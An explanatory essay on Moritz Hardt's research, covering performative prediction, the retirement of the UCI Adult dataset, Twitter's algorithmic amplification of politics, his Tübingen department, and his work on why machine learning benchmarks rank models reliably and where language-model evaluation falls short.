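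Optimality doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. A bank that could drive every borrower into default would predict defaults perfectly. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the loss function can be chosen to reward favourable outcomes as well as accuracy. That is a sensible fix, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are favourable, since the mathematics doesn't determine this.

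Critics outside the field object to the whole approach. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes this literature for treating performativity as a technical problem to solve, and calls for "continuous institutional engagement" instead of a search for equilibrium. The criticism applies to the 2020 paper, which presents stability as desirable for the decision-maker and says little about the people the decisions affect. It applies less to the later work, since Hardt's own students produced the strongest results against relying on equilibrium.

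### Retiring a dataset

Research on fairness also depended heavily on one old dataset, UCI Adult. It contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that used the dataset.

The main fault they identified is the income threshold. In 1994, \$50,000 was at the 76th percentile of incomes in the whole population, but at the 88th among black people and the 89th among women. A program that answered "below \$50,000" for every black person would be right about 88% of the time. A standard classifier was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% for black people and 92.7% for women, whereas real systems often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

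To find out how much this mattered, Ding and her co-authors traced the data to the original survey, rebuilt a slightly larger version with exact incomes and varied the income threshold from \$6,000 to \$70,000. They tested three methods of making a classifier fairer, including one from Hardt's equality of opportunity paper. The methods reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near \$25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near \$50,000. Papers that relied on UCI Adult had probably underestimated this loss of accuracy.

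As a replacement, they built five tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The table gives the figures for 2018. The baseline always predicts the more common answer, and the model is a gradient boosted decision tree, a strong standard method for tabular data.

| What the model predicts | People | Baseline accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
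| Income above \$50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance (low incomes, under 65) | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address a year ago (ages 18 to 35) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The data cover every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, and a free software package, folktables, lets researchers define other tasks and thresholds. In initial tests, the effect of fairness methods varied widely by state. A model trained in one state could be more or less fair when used in another, and larger datasets did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. These results are evidence against any general claim that a method "makes classifiers fair".

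Researchers continued to use UCI Adult. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists it among the most common tasks in fair classification and uses it alongside the new data.

### Politics on Twitter

Hardt is also the last-named author of *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), which used an experiment that Twitter had been running since 2016. When the company began to rank posts by predicted relevance, it randomly chose 1% of its users to keep the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. This control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The researchers compared it with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

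They measured how many people in each group saw at least one post from a given set. An amplification of 0% means the posts reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means ranking doubled their reach. They applied this measure to 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than the largest mainstream left-wing party. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Contrary to a common belief, far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

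For individual politicians, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification. This is compatible with the main result because politicians' audiences can overlap. Two politicians who each reach 1,000 extra people add 2,000 to their party's reach if these are different people, but only 1,000 if they are the same people. A party can therefore gain more reach than its rival even if its individual members gain no more than the rival's.

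The study doesn't explain why the right gained more, and different ways of using Twitter could be part of the reason. The two groups also weren't fully separate, since people with the old timeline still saw posts that others had found through ranking. Huszár and his co-authors think this made the measured effects too small. Twitter had also used the same experiment to improve its ranking, so the system changed over the years. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) later adapted the measure to study X, as Twitter is now called, during the 2024 US election.

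The paper states that Hardt did this work as a paid consultant to Twitter. On his own page, he discloses a 20% consulting agreement with Twitter from 2019 to 2021, after a similar one with Google, and unrestricted research gifts from Twitter in 2019 and 2020, which Berkeley administered. Several co-authors worked for the company, and outsiders could not have run the experiment. These are good reasons to treat the results with care, although Twitter had little reason to want the main finding.

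### Textbooks and students

Hardt wrote two textbooks in these years. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, with Barocas and Narayanan, grew out of courses at Berkeley, Cornell and Princeton, according to its acknowledgments. It argues that statistical criteria can't settle whether a decision system is fair. According to the book, one must first ask whether an institution has a legitimate reason to decide by prediction, and then where the inequalities in its data come from. Answering these questions requires law, causal reasoning and social science.

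Hardt and Benjamin Recht wrote *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a general introduction to machine learning. They present the field as an old practice of predicting from patterns in populations, and credit shared datasets with much of its progress. The later chapters cover causality and sequential decisions, because a model that predicts well from past data may poorly predict what will happen when somebody acts.

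Hardt lists nine former doctoral students. Liu is now an assistant professor at Princeton, Perdomo at New York University and Zrnic at Stanford. Yu Sun is at OpenAI and will become an assistant professor at the University of Washington. John Miller, the first author of *Outside the Echo Chamber*, works at Anthropic. Frances Ding, who led *Retiring Adult*, is at Meta, and Smitha Milli is at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chloe Hsu works at the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Ali Shirali, who finished in 2025, works at the investment firm Voleon.

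## What has he built and argued for in Tübingen?

The Max Planck Society, a publicly funded German organisation for basic research, builds its institutes around directors. A director runs a department, chooses its topics and staff, and has a long-term budget that doesn't depend on winning a grant for each project. Hardt used the position to found a department called Social Foundations of Computation.

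### The department

When the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced Hardt's appointment in 2021, it said his research should help to treat computer science "from the ground up as a social science". Hardt complained that researchers usually treat social problems as a consequence of technology and study them afterwards. He wanted the theory to include people's behaviour and a society's norms from the start.

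The announcement listed four research areas:

- applying machine learning in social and economic settings
- modelling social behaviour mathematically
- checking the validity of statistical methods and of the datasets that scientific communities build
- stating norms and values in mathematical form

The department sets more modest aims in its current statement, *Scientific foundations for machine learning in the social world*. It no longer talks of turning computer science into a social science, and instead promises tools to evaluate algorithmic systems and "possibly contest" them.

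Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who had worked with Hardt on performative prediction at Berkeley, was already a group leader in Tübingen when the institute announced his appointment. She helped build the department and shape its research. The plan was for the department to have about two dozen scientists. Hardt now lists 12 doctoral students, as well as postdocs and group leaders. Max Planck institutes don't award doctorates, and eight of the 12 have a second advisor at a university abroad: three at ETH Zürich, and one each at EPFL in Lausanne, University College London, Cambridge, Oxford and Toronto. Hardt is also an honorary professor at the University of Tübingen.

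Hardt discloses that he co-founded a company called grubel in 2026, but doesn't describe its business. In May 2026, according to the institute's *News & Awards* page, he contributed to the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the company Harvey launched as an open test of how well AI agents handle long legal tasks.

### Why benchmarks should have failed

Much of the department's best-known work concerns benchmarks, the shared tasks, datasets and scores that researchers use to rank competing models. In an invited talk at ICLR, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), Hardt remarked that researchers had done a great deal with benchmarks but knew little about them. He then wrote a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026). An online version appeared in 2025, and Princeton University Press published the hardcover on 6 October 2026.

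The book starts from the puzzle of why machine learning benchmarks have worked. Statisticians advise researchers to lock a test set away, because reusing it invites the overfitting that Hardt had studied in his work on adaptive data analysis. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, the small image dataset that Hardt and his colleagues had once relabelled at random. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2025), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they supported a decade of real progress in image recognition despite breaking the rules.

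His explanation is that the scores were unreliable but the rankings weren't. A model's accuracy often falls sharply on a new dataset, even one that closely resembles the old. But if one model beats another on the first dataset, it usually does so on the second too. In the book, Hardt attributes this mainly to the habits of the research community. For example, researchers look for models that beat the previous best, a principle he had already built into the Ladder.

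### ImageNot

The most direct evidence comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), an experiment that Olawale Salaudeen did with Hardt while an intern in Tübingen. They wanted to find out whether researchers would have made the same progress with a very different dataset from ImageNet, the benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom of the 2010s. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including 147 kinds of dog, with about 1,000 training images per class and labels checked by people.

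ImageNot matches ImageNet only in size. Its classes are arbitrary nouns that don't occur in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter". A program chose its pictures from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the class names, and nobody checked whether the pictures matched their classes.

Salaudeen and Hardt took nine image architectures developed between 2012 and 2022 and trained each from scratch on ImageNot with the same tuning budget. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their scores were much lower. Accuracy ran from 57% for AlexNet, the oldest, to 85% for EfficientNet V2 L on ImageNet, and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. On both datasets, the best model scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet.

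Nine architectures would fall into the same order by luck only once in 362,880 tries, so chance isn't a serious explanation. The choice of architectures is a bigger concern. Salaudeen and Hardt picked popular ones that marked a clear change in design, and an architecture that worked on ImageNet but failed on other data might never have become popular. Popular designs from different years are also probably further apart than close rivals on a leaderboard. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that rankings carried over less cleanly to some smaller and older datasets, although the correlation was still strong. ImageNot is good evidence that the big steps in image recognition didn't depend on ImageNet's particular pictures, but it is weaker evidence about small differences between architectures.

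It also suggests that a benchmark can tolerate a lot of wrong labels. A simple case shows why. Suppose the task has two possible answers and a random share $p$ of the labels are wrong. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$p + (1-2p)\,a.$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a better model still gets a higher score. With 20% of labels wrong, models that are really 90% and 80% accurate score 74% and 68%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 but the order stays the same.

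The department later proved a more surprising result, described in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect only one label per item. In one example, taking a majority vote of three annotators would cut the error rate from 20% to about 10%, but the same budget would then cover only a third as many items, which would hurt the ranking more than the cleaner labels would help it.

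To repair benchmarks, some researchers had proposed dynamic ones, in which people keep adding examples that current models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

### What a score measures

Stable rankings don't show what a benchmark measures. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers treat a few datasets as tests of general abilities that no dataset could represent. The title refers to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world.

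Their objection is about construct validity, or how well a test represents what people claim it measures. When IBM and the American defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests in the 1980s, the tasks were narrow and practical, such as speech recognition and translation, and people could check whether the test resembled the job. ImageNet's makers said it was an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, was supposed to measure general language understanding. Raji and her co-authors argue that such collections contain whatever data the makers could easily get, and don't follow from any theory of vision or language. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to the claims people base on them.

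Hardt concedes nearly all of this. His essay lists the usual complaints, including that benchmarks reward gaming, give a skewed picture of what models can do, reproduce social biases and rely on badly paid annotators. He then writes, "All of this is true." But he argues that while critics have made the case against benchmarks well, nobody has properly made the scientific case for them. If progress in AI is real, he reasons, benchmarks must have done something right, and he thinks it was ranking models.

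This is a fair reply for someone who wants to know which of two methods to develop further, but it doesn't help someone who reads a score as a measure of understanding. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against using their result that way. ImageNot still tests how well a model sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Even if the same model does best at that on two datasets, we learn little about whether it can see in any broader sense.

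### Cramming for the test

Hardt is less confident about the rankings of language models. A researcher who trained an ImageNet model knew exactly what data it had seen. Language models train on much of the internet, and their makers also add material that resembles popular tests, such as questions with sample answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). It makes comparisons unfair, though it isn't cheating, since the model doesn't see the actual test questions.

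They tested 56 language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K has mathematical word problems. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention this kind of training around then. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

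$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to train it, $c_e$ marks where models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

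Next, they gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant, which suggests that their original lead came mostly from better preparation for the tests.

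Two further experiments support this reading. The researchers reproduced a lead of similar size by giving the extra training to only some of the older models, and the lead disappeared once all the models had the training. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice with the format would explain that change, but memorised test questions would not.

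The same training also weakened claims about emergence, the apparent tendency of some abilities to arise suddenly once a model is large enough. After the training, small models that had scored no better than chance on MMLU scored above chance, and accuracy rose more smoothly with computation. At least part of the sudden jump came from small models lacking training for this kind of test. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation, according to the institute's announcement (2025).

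Extra training for every model is a sensible remedy, but it has drawbacks. The evaluator needs computing power and enough suitable practice data, and a developer may have used private data that outsiders can't match. Outsiders also can't freely retrain a model whose developer keeps its weights secret. Whether to adjust at all depends on the purpose. Hardt compares the models to two students, a weaker one who has crammed and a stronger one who hasn't. A researcher choosing a method to build on should prefer the stronger student, but a customer who will use the model as is may be better off with the one who crammed.

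### Combining many tasks into one ranking

Unlike an ImageNet model, a language model is used for many tasks, so newer benchmarks combine results from many tasks. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat such a benchmark as an election, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. "Cardinal" benchmarks average the scores, and "ordinal" ones combine the rankings from each task.

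The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. One of these is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third. If model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two, A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A wins. Now somebody adds model C, which is worse than B on every task but better than A on the two tasks A lost. B's average rank stays at 1.6, but A's worsens to 1.8, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

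This can only happen because the tasks disagree. If A had beaten B on all five, no third model could have reversed their order under this method. But a benchmark whose tasks all agree is hardly better than a single task, and people combine tasks because they want variety.

Zhang and Hardt turned this into two measurements, one of how much a benchmark's tasks disagree and one of how easily irrelevant changes alter its ranking. For ordinal benchmarks, adding weak models is such a change. For cardinal ones, it can be a change of metric, such as stretching the scale on one task, which gives that task more weight in the average. Social Foundations of Computation reports that, across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse a benchmark was, the more sensitive its ranking was to trivial changes. The group also released *BenchBench* (2024), a software package that lets others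 run the same checks.

Arrow's theorem strictly applies only to ordinal benchmarks, so for cardinal ones the evidence for the trade-off comes from measurements. In both cases, an overall ranking of language models depends partly on which models are included and how its makers chose to combine the results. Someone who needs a model for one task can avoid this problem by looking only at results for that task.

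### Models as judges

The last difficulty is marking the answers. Expert marking is slow and expensive, and few people may be able to mark answers to the hardest questions. Developers therefore often use one language model to judge another, but these judges are biased, for instance in favour of their own answers. Statisticians have proposed having the judge mark a very large number of answers and people mark a few of the same ones, then using the difference to estimate and remove the judge's bias.

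Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save. If the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. For example, 1,000 human labels plus unlimited labels from the judge give a result at most about as precise as 2,000 human labels would.

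A simplified example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The judge marks an answer as right if it agrees with its own. Because the judge is wrong as often as the model, it produces about as many false marks as there are real mistakes to find. In general, $n$ human labels plus unlimited marks from the judge are worth about

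$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. In this example $\rho^2$ is about 0.39, so 1,000 labels are worth about 1,640. If both models get better at the same rate, $\rho^2$ approaches one half and the value approaches 2,000.

Doubling the labels also improves precision only modestly. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error falls from about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 labels to 0.67 with 2,000. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical limit. ICLR chose this paper, too, for an oral presentation in 2025.

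The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly better than the model it grades, so strong models can still save a lot of human work in testing weaker ones. But people usually most want to test the newest and strongest model, and there is no better model to judge it. The result also covers only cases where people can supply correct labels, so it offers no way to grade answers to questions that nobody can answer.

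### Public views on evaluation and risk

In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* introduced Hardt as someone who believes that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but that researchers can fix them. In an essay the previous year, he called the shortage of people able to evaluate new models an "existential" problem, by which he meant a threat to benchmarking. He suggested that researchers ask why benchmarks worked and what they are for.

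Hardt says he is particularly drawn to the criticism that benchmarks serve the aims of industry and give large technology companies a structural advantage. In 2021 he also argued that statistical models need a social foundation, especially when a computer makes a decision instead of a person.

Neither the essay nor his department's statement of aims takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI or on any particular law, and a news search found no other statement by him on either subject.
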